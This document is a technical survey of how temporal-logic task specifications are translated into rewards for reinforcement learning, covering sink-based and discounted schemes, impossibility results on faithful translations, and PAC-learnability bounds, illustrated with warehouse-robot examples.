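This can go wrong because a nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one path through it succeeds. Finding that path may require seeing the whole trace, but the agent has to choose each step before seeing the rest. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at every step, and the automaton must guess each toss in advance and reaches a dead end if the guess is wrong. Every sequence of tosses has one path that guesses correctly throughout, so the automaton accepts every trace and the true satisfaction probability is 1. But the agent guesses n tosses correctly with probability 0.5ⁿ, so its probability of success in the product is 0.

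Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, call an automaton "good for MDPs" if these two probabilities are equal in every MDP. The best-known automata of this kind are limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have an initial part and a final part. The final part is deterministic, contains all the marked transitions and has no way back to the initial part. In the version that Bozkurt and colleagues use, the only guess is when and where to jump from the initial part to the final one.

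For F G base, the initial part can be a single state, *roaming*, that loops on every label. At any moment the agent may jump to *settled*, where every step at the base is marked and any step away leads to a trap. Jumping too early makes the run fail, but waiting does no harm, because acceptance depends only on what happens infinitely often. The agent can therefore wait until it reaches a position where it can stay at the base forever. It needs to know its own position, which it does, but it doesn't have to predict chance events.

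In the 2 × 2 grid, the automaton has one jump for each goal. The robot moves once, sees where it landed and takes the matching jump, so a single reward function covers both goals. During training it will sometimes take the wrong jump. Bozkurt and colleagues note that it can't undo the jump in that episode, but it can choose differently in the next.

Standard translations produce limit-deterministic automata that are good for MDPs, though not every limit-deterministic automaton is. The translation Hahn and colleagues use starts from an ordinary nondeterministic automaton. The initial part of the resulting automaton tracks every state the original could be in, and the jump selects some of these states for the final part to follow. Hahn, Perez and colleagues later wrote in *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata* that the direct translations from Rabin automata had failed and that good-for-MDPs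 Büchi automata made it possible to repair them.

### A sink behind every marked transition

The second counterexample remains, because it involves a Büchi condition and the problem comes from rewarding each marked transition. Hahn and colleagues (2018) change what the agent is rewarded for. They add a new state, the sink, and choose a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent takes a marked transition, it goes to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues as normal with probability ζ. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and no reward for anything else, so its expected reward is its probability of reaching the sink.

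A run that takes n marked transitions avoids the sink with probability ζⁿ, so it reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζⁿ. If the run takes infinitely many marked transitions, it reaches the sink with probability 1, however long the gaps between them. If it takes only a few and ζ is close to 1, the probability is small. With ζ = 0.99 and five marked transitions, the probability is about 0.05.

In the second counterexample, the frequency of acceptance no longer matters. The safe policy earns 1, and the risky policy earns 0.9 because a robot in the unsafe cell never takes a marked transition.

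In general, the reward can slightly overstate a policy's satisfaction probability. Let a be the policy's satisfaction probability in the product, p(ζ) its probability of reaching the sink, and f the expected number of marked transitions it takes before the run settles into the component where it will stay. Then

a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) × f.

The first inequality holds because an accepting run reaches the sink with probability 1. For the second, consider a run that takes k marked transitions and then settles in a component that has none. It reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Averaged over all runs, this adds at most (1 − ζ) × f to the reward.

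The main theorem follows. There is a threshold ζ′ below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability. A sufficient condition is

(1 − ζ′) × f_max < δ.

f_max is the largest value of f over all positional policies and starting states, and δ is the gap between the highest and next-highest satisfaction probabilities that positional policies achieve. There are finitely many deterministic positional policies, so f_max is finite and δ is positive. An inferior policy's satisfaction probability is at least δ below the best, and its reward exceeds that probability by less than δ, so its reward stays below that of the best policy.

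For example, if no policy takes more than 20 marked transitions on average before settling, and the second-best policy is 0.1 below the best, any ζ above 0.995 is high enough. If some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, because a policy that is certain to reach the sink has no chance of settling in a component without marked transitions.

In other cases the designer has to pick ζ without knowing f_max or δ, since both depend on the unknown transition probabilities. *An Impossibility Result for Automata-Theoretic RL* is about the limits of such automatic translations.

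### Experiments in Mungojerrie

Hahn and colleagues built *Mungojerrie*, a University of Colorado Boulder tool, to test the method. It constructs the product and lets a learning algorithm interact with it. To check the result, a model checker with full access to the MDP, including the transition probabilities hidden from the learner, then computes the exact probability that the learned policy satisfies the objective.

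The 2018 paper tested the learner on 21 models. In each of them, the learner's estimate of the highest satisfaction probability agreed with the model checker's result. That probability was 1 in 19 models, including both counterexamples and versions of Sadigh and colleagues' grid and traffic tasks. In the other two, it was 0.823 for a small slippery ice grid and 0.5 for the remaining model. All the models were small. The largest, the traffic network, had 122 states and a 9-state automaton.

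Even correct value estimates don't always determine a good policy. Suppose a product has one state and two actions, and only the first action takes a marked transition. Both actions have value 1, because an agent that takes the second one now can still take the first one later. But an agent that always takes the second action never satisfies the objective. Mungojerrie avoids this by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value, so the agent takes the marked transition infinitely often with probability 1.

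The "deferred" model shows how ζ affects learning in practice. The agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first has marked transitions along its length but ends in a component with none, so its true satisfaction probability is 0. The second has no marked transitions until it reaches an accepting component, so its satisfaction probability is 1. For each value of ζ, Hahn and colleagues trained the agent for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged the results of five experiments.

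When ζ was low, the agent almost always fell into the sink along the first chain. Q-learning estimated the same value for both chains, so the policy chose between them at random and its satisfaction probability was 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimated value of the first chain fell. Once the two estimates were distinguishable, the policy switched entirely to the second chain, and its satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate for the first chain reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

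This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows any ζ here because the second chain has satisfaction probability 1. If the first chain had 20 marked transitions, its chance of reaching the sink would be 1 − ζ²⁰. At ζ = 0.5 that is 0.999999, too close to 1 for a learner with noisy estimates to tell apart. At ζ = 0.99 it is 0.18. So the designer may need a higher ζ than the theorem requires.

The amount of training matters too. Mungojerrie's documentation includes a small environment where the task F G x ∨ G F y can be satisfied with probability 1. With the default 20,000 episodes, the learned policy reaches that probability. After 5,000 episodes it reaches only 0.5, and another 5,000 episodes raise this to 1. These runs use an automatically generated automaton with nine states. With a three-state automaton written by hand, 700 episodes are enough. Each figure comes from a single run, but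 they show that a faithful reward doesn't ensure a good policy if training stops too soon.

The tool also implements several other reward schemes, including Sadigh and colleagues', with a note that it "may produce incorrect results".

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues identify a problem with learning from the sink reward without discounting. In a part of the product with no marked transitions, there is never any reward, so Q-learning only requires each estimate to equal the best estimate at the next state. Setting all the estimates to 0 or all to 1 meets this requirement, but only 0 is correct. If the learner starts with every estimate at 1, no update will lower them, and it will value states from which it cannot succeed as highly as success itself. A discount factor γ below 1 removes the false solution, because a value that equals γ times itself must be 0.

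An ordinary discount factor, however, would again favour frequent acceptance. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore use two discount factors and mark states instead of transitions. In a marked state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B. In any other state, it receives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. In their experiments, γ_B was 0.99 and γ was 0.99999.

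To see the effect, recall the policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps and the one that makes progress at every step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never. Starting from a marked state, the first policy's value v satisfies

v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ⁹ v, so v = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ⁹) ≈ 0.99.

The second policy's value is about 0.5, so the more reliable policy ranks higher. If both discount factors were 0.99, the first policy's value would be only 0.10 and the second would rank higher. The second discount doesn't completely remove the effect of time, though. With Bozkurt and colleagues' settings, a policy that visits a marked state every thousand steps has a value of only about 0.5, so tasks with long gaps between these visits need a γ even closer to 1.

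The factor γ_B works much like ζ. A run that passes through three marked states and then fails earns at most 1 − γ_B³, or about 0.03. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as both discount factors approach 1, provided γ approaches 1 faster, meaning that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. As with ζ, there is a threshold beyond which the policy with the highest value also has the highest satisfaction probability.

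They tested the scheme on a 20-cell grid, where a robot had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell and never enter an unsafe one. This task has the same form as the first counterexample. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. From the starting corner, the shortest route had a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a different route that reached a safe cell with probability 1.

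### Earlier rewards

Another drawback of the sink is that the agent waits a long time for any reward. At ζ = 0.99, it takes 100 marked transitions on average to get there, and at ζ = 0.9999 it takes 10,000. *Reward Shaping* offers a simple change, which is to keep the sink but pay 1 for every marked transition, whether or not it leads there. Each marked transition ends the run with the same probability, 1 − ζ, so

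p(ζ) = (1 − ζ) × expected total reward.

The two rewards differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all policies in the same order, and the theorem about the threshold still applies.

The agent again earns 1 per marked transition, as under the rule that failed in the second counterexample, but the sink limits how much it can collect. At ζ = 0.99, a policy that satisfies the objective with certainty earns 100 on average, whether it takes a marked transition at every step or once a day. The safe policy in the counterexample therefore earns 100 and the risky one 90.

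The designer can also leave out the sink and give a reward of 1 for the first marked transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. The discount then applies only when the agent earns a reward, so the time between rewards doesn't matter. This scheme has one parameter, while Bozkurt and colleagues' has two that depend on each other. According to *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the scheme with two discount factors is hard to fit into off-the-shelf learning algorithms, while a scheme with a single discount parameter works with them and still gives frequent rewards.

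Rewards can come sooner still if the automaton marks partial progress. In the corridor task, the automaton takes one marked transition per round trip, so the robot earns nothing for reaching the right-hand end. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses an automaton with several accepting sets, which would be one for each end of the corridor. The method records which sets the run has visited, and rewards the agent for a transition in any set that it hasn't visited for a certain number of steps. The robot would then earn a reward at both ends, but none for staying at one of them. The paper shows that the method can learn an optimal policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

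All these schemes were designed around discounting or runs that end in a sink. Kazemi and colleagues instead use average reward for an agent that learns in one continuous run without resets. In their experiments, this worked better in that setting than competing methods based on discounting. They guarantee convergence when the agent can reach every state from every other and the specification is an "absolute liveness" property, which means that an acceptable trace stays acceptable if any finite sequence of events is added before it. G F base has this property, but G ¬unsafe doesn't, because a single visit to the forklifts permanently violates it.

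## Does the translated reward always favour the right policy?

The sink method favours the right policy only if ζ is above a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and the scheme with two discount factors has a similar threshold. Whether a rule can work without such a threshold depends on how the agent's rewards are added up and how much of the run they can take into account.

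### What counts as a faithful translation

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a translation as a computable rule that takes the states, actions, starting state, labelling function and specification, and returns a reward. The translation is faithful (the paper's term is "optimality preserving") if, for every possible transition function, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification.

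The rule doesn't take the transition probabilities as input because the learner doesn't know them. In the warehouse, the rule can use the list of 60 states and the four actions, but not how often the wheels spin or whether a shelf blocks a cell. The same reward therefore has to work however often the wheels spin and whichever cells are blocked.

### Why no discounted reward is faithful

Suppose a robot has to deliver one parcel, which is the reachability task F delivered, and there are two ways out of the base. A steep ramp takes it to the drop-off in one step with probability 0.9; otherwise it tips over and never delivers. The other way is through a jammed door, where each push takes one step and gets the robot to the drop-off with probability 0.01. A robot that keeps pushing delivers with probability 1, so the door is the right choice.

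The obvious reward is 1 on arrival. As Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out, discounting turns this into γᵏ for a run that first reaches the goal at step k. The two returns are therefore

ramp: 0.9γ, door: 0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ).

At γ = 0.99, the ramp has a value of about 0.89 and pushing has a value of about 0.50, so the agent takes the ramp. Pushing has the higher value only when γ is above about 0.9989. If each push works with probability 0.001 instead, this threshold rises to about 0.9999.

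| γ | Ramp | Door, 0.01 per push | Door, 0.001 per push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.497 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.909 |

In general, if each push works with a small probability p, the agent chooses the door only when 1 − γ is less than about p/9. So whatever γ the designer picks, some door is stiff enough to make the agent take the ramp. If the ramp worked 99% of the time, the threshold on γ for the first door would rise from 0.9989 to about 0.9999.

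Rewarding the robot for each push would not avoid this, because Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward is faithful for reachability, even if it depends on the whole history. To see why, suppose the designer has chosen a reward between 0 and 1 per step, with γ = 0.99, so no return exceeds 100.

In an environment where the ramp always works and the door never opens, only the ramp is the right choice, so its return must be higher than the door's by some margin, say 1. If each push instead opens the door with a probability of one in a million, the chance that it opens within 528 pushes is about 0.05%, which adds at most about 0.05 to the expected return of pushing. Later openings add less than 0.5, because everything after the first 528 steps adds less than that to a return. If the ramp also fails once in a thousand attempts, its return falls by at most 0.1. The ramp's return is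 still higher by more than 0.3, although the door now leads to a delivery with probability 1 and the ramp doesn't.

The argument holds for any margin and any γ below 1, with smaller probabilities where necessary. It works because 528 failed pushes look the same whether the door is stiff or welded shut, so even a reward that depends on the full history can't distinguish the two cases in time. A similar proof covers safety objectives.

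Despite the theorem, discounting can work in particular environments. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor" below 1, and that for any γ above it, all policies with the highest discounted return also have the highest average reward. The paper also gives an upper bound on this factor, but the bound depends on the MDP's rewards and transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know the probabilities can't calculate it.

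### Changing the environment or the objective

The sink method also changes the environment, by adding a state and a chance of moving to it. Alur and colleagues call this a sampling-based reduction, because software can simulate the changed environment using only samples from the original. The scheme with two discount factors is also a reduction of this kind. Alur and colleagues show that a single discount factor γ has the same effect if each visit to a marked state also has a 1 − γ_B/γ chance of ending the run, with the rewards rescaled to match. With Bozkurt and colleagues' settings, that chance is about 1%. So both methods end the run with a small probability whenever the agent makes progress. In practice, designers choose a large default value for ζ or γ and hope that it's above the threshold.

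A learner rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so a designer wants nearly maximal reward to imply a nearly maximal satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues call a reduction with this property robust. They prove that no robust reduction from safety objectives to discounted rewards exists if the reduction can't depend on the transition probabilities and takes at most one real step per simulated step.

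A tiny change in probabilities can completely change which policy is safest. Suppose a robot on a ledge can stay put or jump. If the ledge is perfectly firm and every jump ends among the forklifts, staying is safe with probability 1 and jumping with probability 0. Now suppose the robot slips off the ledge with probability one in a million per step, and a jump lands in a safe bay with the same probability. A robot that stays for ever will eventually slip, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Jumping at once is better, with a satisfaction probability of one in a million. Each policy's discounted return is nearly the same in both environments. If jumping has the highest return in the second, it must therefore have nearly the highest in the first, where it is certain to fail.

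Another option is to discount the specification itself. In the logic studied in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), a trace gets a higher value if it reaches its goal sooner or, when failure is unavoidable, if it delays the failure. This logic has a learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee, which ordinary LTL lacks. The best policy may need more memory as the discount factor rises, and it can need infinite memory if a formula uses several discount factors. The objective is sensible if the designer prefers early deliveries, but if they want the parcel to arrive as reliably as possible, the mismatch is now in the specification instead of the translation.

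### Averaging works for reaching and avoiding

Limit-average reward doesn't penalise delay, and Alur and colleagues use it to obtain a faithful translation for reachability. The reward machine has two states. It gives a reward of 0 per step until the robot delivers and 1 per step from then on. A run that delivers has a long-run average of 1, however late the delivery, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the satisfaction probability, which is 0.9 for the ramp and 1 for the door, however stiff the door is.

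For the safety objective, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the robot enters the unsafe cell and 0 from then on. Early events normally don't affect a limit average, but here the machine's state records that the robot entered the cell, which changes every later reward.

G F base is harder because no single event determines whether it holds. Giving a reward of 1 for each step at the base can favour a risky policy that visits often over a reliable one that visits rarely, as in Hahn and colleagues' second counterexample. A machine with more memory could give 1 at each visit and for the nine steps after it, but a robot that returns every thousand steps would still average only 0.01. If the machine instead gave 1 at every step after the first visit, a robot that visited once and never returned would receive the maximum average reward.

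Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that reads only labels has this problem. They show that for any such machine there is an environment in which the wrong policy earns more. The proof has three steps:

- Feed the machine nothing but *base* labels. It has finitely many states, so it ends up in a cycle with some average reward. Do the same with labels that never contain *base*. Every cycle of the *base* kind must have a higher average than every cycle of the other kind, or the machine would fail in an environment where the agent simply chooses between the two. There are finitely many cycles, so the difference is at least some ε > 0.
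- Build a trace that goes round a cycle without *base* m times, reads *base* once, returns to the start of the cycle and repeats. It contains *base* infinitely often, so it's acceptable. But as m grows, its average reward falls to that of the cycle without *base*, or below.
- Let the agent choose between this trace, with certainty, and a trace with *base* at every step, which it gets with a probability slightly below 1 and otherwise never sees *base* again. For large m, the risky choice has the higher average reward.

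The environment in the last step depends on the machine, because the gaps between visits must be long compared with the machine's memory. This doesn't settle whether a machine designed for one particular set of states could work, which Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem.

### Paying the agent for keeping to a loop

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le and colleagues solved the problem with a faithful translation from every ω-regular objective to a reward machine with limit-average reward. The machine reads states and actions as well as labels, and it rewards the agent at every step for following an acceptable loop instead of rewarding each visit.

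Suppose a robot moves between two cells, a base and a charger. At the charger it can stay or go to the base, and from the base it always returns to the charger. The task is G F base, which means visiting the base infinitely often. The two cells and all their actions form an accepting end component. If every step inside this component gives a reward of 1, a robot that stays at the charger forever receives the maximum reward but fails the task.

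Le and colleagues therefore use accepting simple end components, which permit only one action in each state. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. Here, the robot goes from the charger to the base and back. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the robot takes these actions. If the robot stays at the charger even once, the machine moves to a state where the reward is 0 for ever. A robot that keeps to the permitted actions visits every state in the component, including the base, infinitely often with probability 1. Since the machine gives a reward at every step, a loop of a thousand steps is worth as much as a loop of two. When several simple components overlap, a fixed order determines which one the agent has to follow.

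Two inequalities show that the translation is faithful. For every policy π,

average reward of π ≤ satisfaction probability of π,

because a run earns 1 in the long run only if it stays in an accepting component, apart from runs with total probability zero. For every policy π there is also a policy π′ with

satisfaction probability of π ≤ average reward of π′.

The policy π′ follows π until it enters one of the simple components, then takes only the permitted actions. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and any policy that earns that reward also satisfies the objective with that probability. By the same reasoning, a policy within ε of the highest reward is within ε of the highest satisfaction probability. The theorem about the ledge doesn't rule this out, because limit-average reward, unlike discounted reward, can also change abruptly when a probability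 moves away from zero.

So far the designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The full construction removes this requirement by adding a flag and a record of every transition the agent has seen. The machine identifies simple components in the part of the environment seen so far, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent is in one of them and the flag is up. The flag goes down when the agent departs from the permitted action and the resulting transition is already on the record. It goes back up when the agent discovers a new transition.

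At first, the machine may reward a loop that looks safe only because the robot hasn't yet slipped out of it. If the robot keeps repeating the same actions, every transition with positive probability eventually occurs, and the machine then corrects its record. With probability 1, a loop that earns reward forever is an accepting component. In the petrol station task, the car earns nothing until it has made its one visit to the station and then stayed on the road for a step. It then earns 1 per step unless it visits the station again.

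This result is compatible with both of Alur and colleagues' theorems. Their reachability theorem concerns discounting, and their theorem on G F b concerns machines that read only labels and have to work with every set of states. Le and colleagues' machine uses a long-run average and is built for a particular set of states, so it can recognise a loop of any length that occurs there. Shao states that reward machines are less expressive than LTL because they cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. That fits machines that read only labels, but not those that also read states and actions and use a long-run average.

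The drawback is the machine's size. The corridor robot, with three cells, two actions and a two-state automaton, has 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 conceivable transitions in its product. The record can be any subset of these, so even this simple task has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible records. If the designer can list the possible transitions in advance, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton. This is often realistic, since a floor plan shows where a robot can go even when nobody knows how often its wheels will spin.

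Le and colleagues' paper contains no experiments, and Palasamudram and colleagues note that its method has no implementation. For now, the construction mainly shows that a faithful translation is possible. Palasamudram and colleagues' own method learns to reach a goal without converting it to a reward.

### Averaging without resets

Kazemi and colleagues train the robot in one continuous run. Their average-reward algorithm, Differential Q-learning, is guaranteed to converge only in a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other.

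Running the automaton alongside the environment can break this condition. For example, the task F G base ∨ F G ¬base is to settle either at the base or away from it. The automaton commits to one of the two options and can't switch to the other, so the product isn't communicating even if the robot can drive anywhere.

They let the agent reset the automaton to its initial state at any time, for a penalty c, while the robot stays where it is. Apart from this penalty, the reward is 1 for each accepting transition and 0 otherwise. The resets make the product communicating, but they also erase the automaton's record of what happened before the last reset, which would be dangerous for a task like G ¬unsafe. The method is therefore limited to absolute liveness properties, whose acceptable traces stay acceptable whatever happened beforehand. An LTL formula φ expresses such a property if it is satisfiable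 and equivalent to F φ.

| Formula | Absolute liveness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F delivered | yes | An earlier stretch can't undo a delivery |
| G F base | yes | Only what happens infinitely often matters |
| F G base | yes | The robot may settle at any time |
| G(request → F delivered) | no | An order placed in front of a trace with no deliveries stays open |
| G ¬unsafe | no | One earlier accident violates it |

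The fourth formula is a liveness property, so absolute liveness is a stricter condition than liveness. A designer can turn any satisfiable φ into an absolute liveness property by writing F φ, but this changes the task. For example, F G ¬unsafe permits any finite number of accidents.

For absolute liveness properties in a communicating MDP, a reward of 1 per accepting transition can't favour a risky policy as it did in Hahn and colleagues' counterexample. The highest probability of satisfying such a property is either 0 or 1, because the agent can always get back to a state from which it can succeed. Alur and colleagues' proof for G F b also relies on a dead end, which a communicating MDP doesn't have.

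Even so, the translation isn't faithful in the strict sense. The penalty c has to be large enough to stop the agent from resetting for ever. Any c below −1/p is enough, where p is the lowest long-run frequency of resets among the simple policies that never stop resetting. If one of them resets every 200 steps, c has to be below −200. This threshold depends on the unknown probabilities, like the thresholds for ζ and γ. The guarantee also covers only positional policies on the product. For the task F G base, a robot could stay at the base for one step, leave and reset, stay for two steps, leave and reset, and so on. Its average reward would approach the maximum of 1, even though it never stays at the base for good.

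The same approach can put a specification first and an ordinary reward second. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays at a sorting table but must also visit the base again and again. Each trip to the base takes two steps, which earn nothing, so staying at the table for k steps between trips gives an average reward of k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 when k = 198. The robot can reach a long-run average of 1 only by increasing k without limit, so the best policy needs unlimited memory and visits the base ever more rarely.

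Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the reward machine, which lets the designer get as close to the best average reward as they want. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β. The agent then earns less than the lowest ordinary reward until it takes an accepting transition, which switches the bit back to 0. A smaller β gives a higher average reward, but the agent takes accepting transitions less often.

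### How the methods compare in experiments

Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with the sink method and the two-discount scheme. They first trained each method in continuous runs without resets, trying 200 random combinations of settings per task for 10 million steps each. On many tasks, the two older methods learned only policies with satisfaction probability 0. The average-reward method found a policy with probability 1 on every task, though not with every combination. Both older methods were designed for training with resets, so the experiment mainly shows that they depend on resets.

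The differences were much smaller when the older methods were allowed resets and all settings were tuned by hand. The average-reward method, still without resets, was the fastest on three of the ten tasks and tied on another. On a small grid of slippery ice it took 0.99 seconds, compared with 20.23 for the sink method and 9.88 for the two-discount method. On the "doublegrid" task it was slower, taking 16.43 seconds to the sink method's 3.45 and the two-discount method's 3.09. Average reward is therefore the better choice when a robot can't be reset, but otherwise users can choose whichever method is most convenient.

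In seven tasks that combined a specification with an ordinary reward, the learned policies always satisfied the specification with probability 1. The average reward was within 0.004 of the best possible value in six tasks and 0.1 below it in the seventh. The penalty was again tuned by hand. In the hand-tuned comparison with the older methods, a model checker confirmed the policies. A designer without a model of the environment would not know the threshold and could not run this check.

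### A correct formula with a hackable reward

An unfaithful translation is a proxy reward in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, with the satisfaction probability as the true return. Switching from the jammed door to the ramp raises the proxy from 0.50 to 0.89 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.9. The specification is correct and the sensors work correctly, yet the agent earns more reward by doing worse at the task. Although the designer doesn't set the rewards by hand, they still choose γ.

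Faithfulness is a weaker condition than unhackability, because it requires only that the policies that maximise the reward also maximise the satisfaction probability. If the robot with the charger sometimes stays there for an extra step but keeps visiting the base, its satisfaction probability is 1, but Le and colleagues' machine gives it an average reward of 0. If it instead tosses a coin at the start and either follows the permitted loop or stays at the charger for ever, its satisfaction probability and average reward are both 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the reward and lowers the satisfaction probability, so this faithful reward is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

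The reversal is less worrying here because the average reward never exceeds the satisfaction probability, so a policy with an average reward of 0.95 satisfies the objective with probability at least 0.95. The sink reward can exceed the satisfaction probability when ζ is too low. In Hahn and colleagues' "deferred" model, a policy that never satisfies the objective could earn almost the full reward.

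This kind of hacking is also easier to detect than the hacking in the boat race, where nobody had written down the true objective. Here the objective is written as a formula, so anyone with a good model of the environment can compute the probability that the trained policy satisfies it, without using the reward.

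## How sure can a learner be that its policy is good?

A model checker needs a model of the environment to compute a policy's exact satisfaction probability, but a learner has only the transitions it has observed. The most useful guarantee for a learner would be a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the policy's satisfaction probability must be within ε of the highest possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because these are unknown.

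Yang and colleagues proved that every finitary LTL objective, meaning one that a fixed number of steps always decides, has a PAC guarantee, and that no other LTL objective does. Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety objectives at about the same time, and their proof also adapts to reachability. Limit-average rewards can express safety, so they have no PAC guarantee either, and Le and colleagues' faithful translation into such rewards can't supply one.

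### Two jammed doors

Three states are enough to show the problem. A robot stands in front of two jammed doors, one leading to the drop-off and the other to a pit with no way out. Each push opens the door with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. The drop-off is behind the left door in one version of the environment and behind the right door in the other. The task is F delivered. A robot that always pushes the correct door delivers with probability 1, and one that always pushes the wrong door never delivers.

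Until a door opens, both versions produce exactly the same observations. No policy can do well in both, because its two satisfaction probabilities add up to 1: any push that opens a door leads to the drop-off in one version and to the pit in the other. Tossing a coin before each push gives 0.5 in both, which is far from the best in either. So the learner has to see a door open, and the chance of that within N samples is at most

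1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a billion and N is a million, this is about 0.1%. The rest of the time the learner can only guess. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. No single N is large enough for every p. The result holds even if a simulator lets the learner try any action in any state.

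The same construction works for every objective that isn't finitary. Yang and colleagues show that each of these objectives has some stretch of events that can repeat any number of times without settling whether the objective is met. For G ¬unsafe, it is a stretch of safe driving, since an accident can always follow. They put the two doors at the end of that stretch. One door leads to the stretch repeating forever, and the other leads to a continuation with the opposite result.

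A deadline removes the difficulty. If the parcel has to arrive within 20 pushes and p is one in a billion, even the correct door gives a success probability of only about 0.00000002, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, a moderate number of pushes is enough to tell the doors apart.

Yang and colleagues also ran the methods of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues in the mirror-image environments. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. With Bozkurt and colleagues' method, the success rate rose towards 100% for every p as samples increased, but the number of samples needed to reach 90% grew steeply as p fell. The other methods behaved similarly. So the algorithms learn, but a user who doesn't know p can't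 tell how much training is enough.

### Why discounted returns have a guarantee

Algorithms that maximise a discounted return do have PAC guarantees, because distant events hardly affect the return. A learner that accepts a small error can therefore ignore everything after a fixed number of steps. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities also change the return only slightly. Under a safety objective they can matter much more, as the example of the robot on the ledge showed.

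But a policy can meet this guarantee and still fail the task. Suppose the robot at the two doors gets a reward of 1 for a delivery, and p is again one in a billion. Choosing the correct door then has a return of about 0.0000001, and choosing the wrong door has a return of 0. For any practical ε, both policies count as nearly optimal, even though the one that chooses the wrong door is certain to end in the pit.

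Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) give a more general criterion in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for H steps have values within ε of each other. Every such objective has a PAC guarantee. The proof cuts each run off after H steps, treats every possible history as a separate state, and applies a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length. If a program can compute the value of any run to any desired accuracy, the objective is uniformly continuous and a program can also compute H, so the whole learning procedure is computable.

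For an objective whose value is always 1 or 0, uniform continuity is the same as being finitary, because with ε below 1, runs that agree for the first H steps must get the same value. In general, uniform continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, and it doesn't make learning practical. With the warehouse's 60 states and four actions, there are about 6 × 10²³ conceivable ten-step histories.

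The criterion covers discounted reward machines and Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with both discount factors fixed. Yang and colleagues write that the argument extends to Hahn and colleagues' sink method, but that can be true only if the learner discounts the reward for reaching the sink. Without a discount, reaching the sink is a reachability task with no time limit, so the two-door counterexample applies. With either scheme, the guarantee covers the reward at the chosen settings, not the satisfaction probability, so the unknown threshold is still a problem.

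### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

If the robot were told that p was at least 0.001, it could calculate how long to keep pushing. Several algorithms offer PAC guarantees for objectives without a deadline by assuming that the designer can supply a number like this.

The simplest is a lower bound p on every transition probability that isn't zero. If an action has an outcome that the learner hasn't seen yet, the chance of missing it n times in a row is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The learner can therefore rule out unseen outcomes, with a chance of error of at most δ, by trying the action

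n ≥ ln δ/ln(1 − p)

times. For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is 688 tries. It then knows which transitions are possible, and so where the end components are.

Estimating the probabilities accurately takes far more data. Palasamudram and colleagues, building on an algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, require each relevant transition to appear at least

32 ln(2/δ′) r²/(ε² p²ʳ)

times. Here δ′ is the failure probability allotted to one transition, and r is a number of steps large enough that stopping there changes the result by at most ε/4. Even with p = 0.1, r = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.01, this comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁶.

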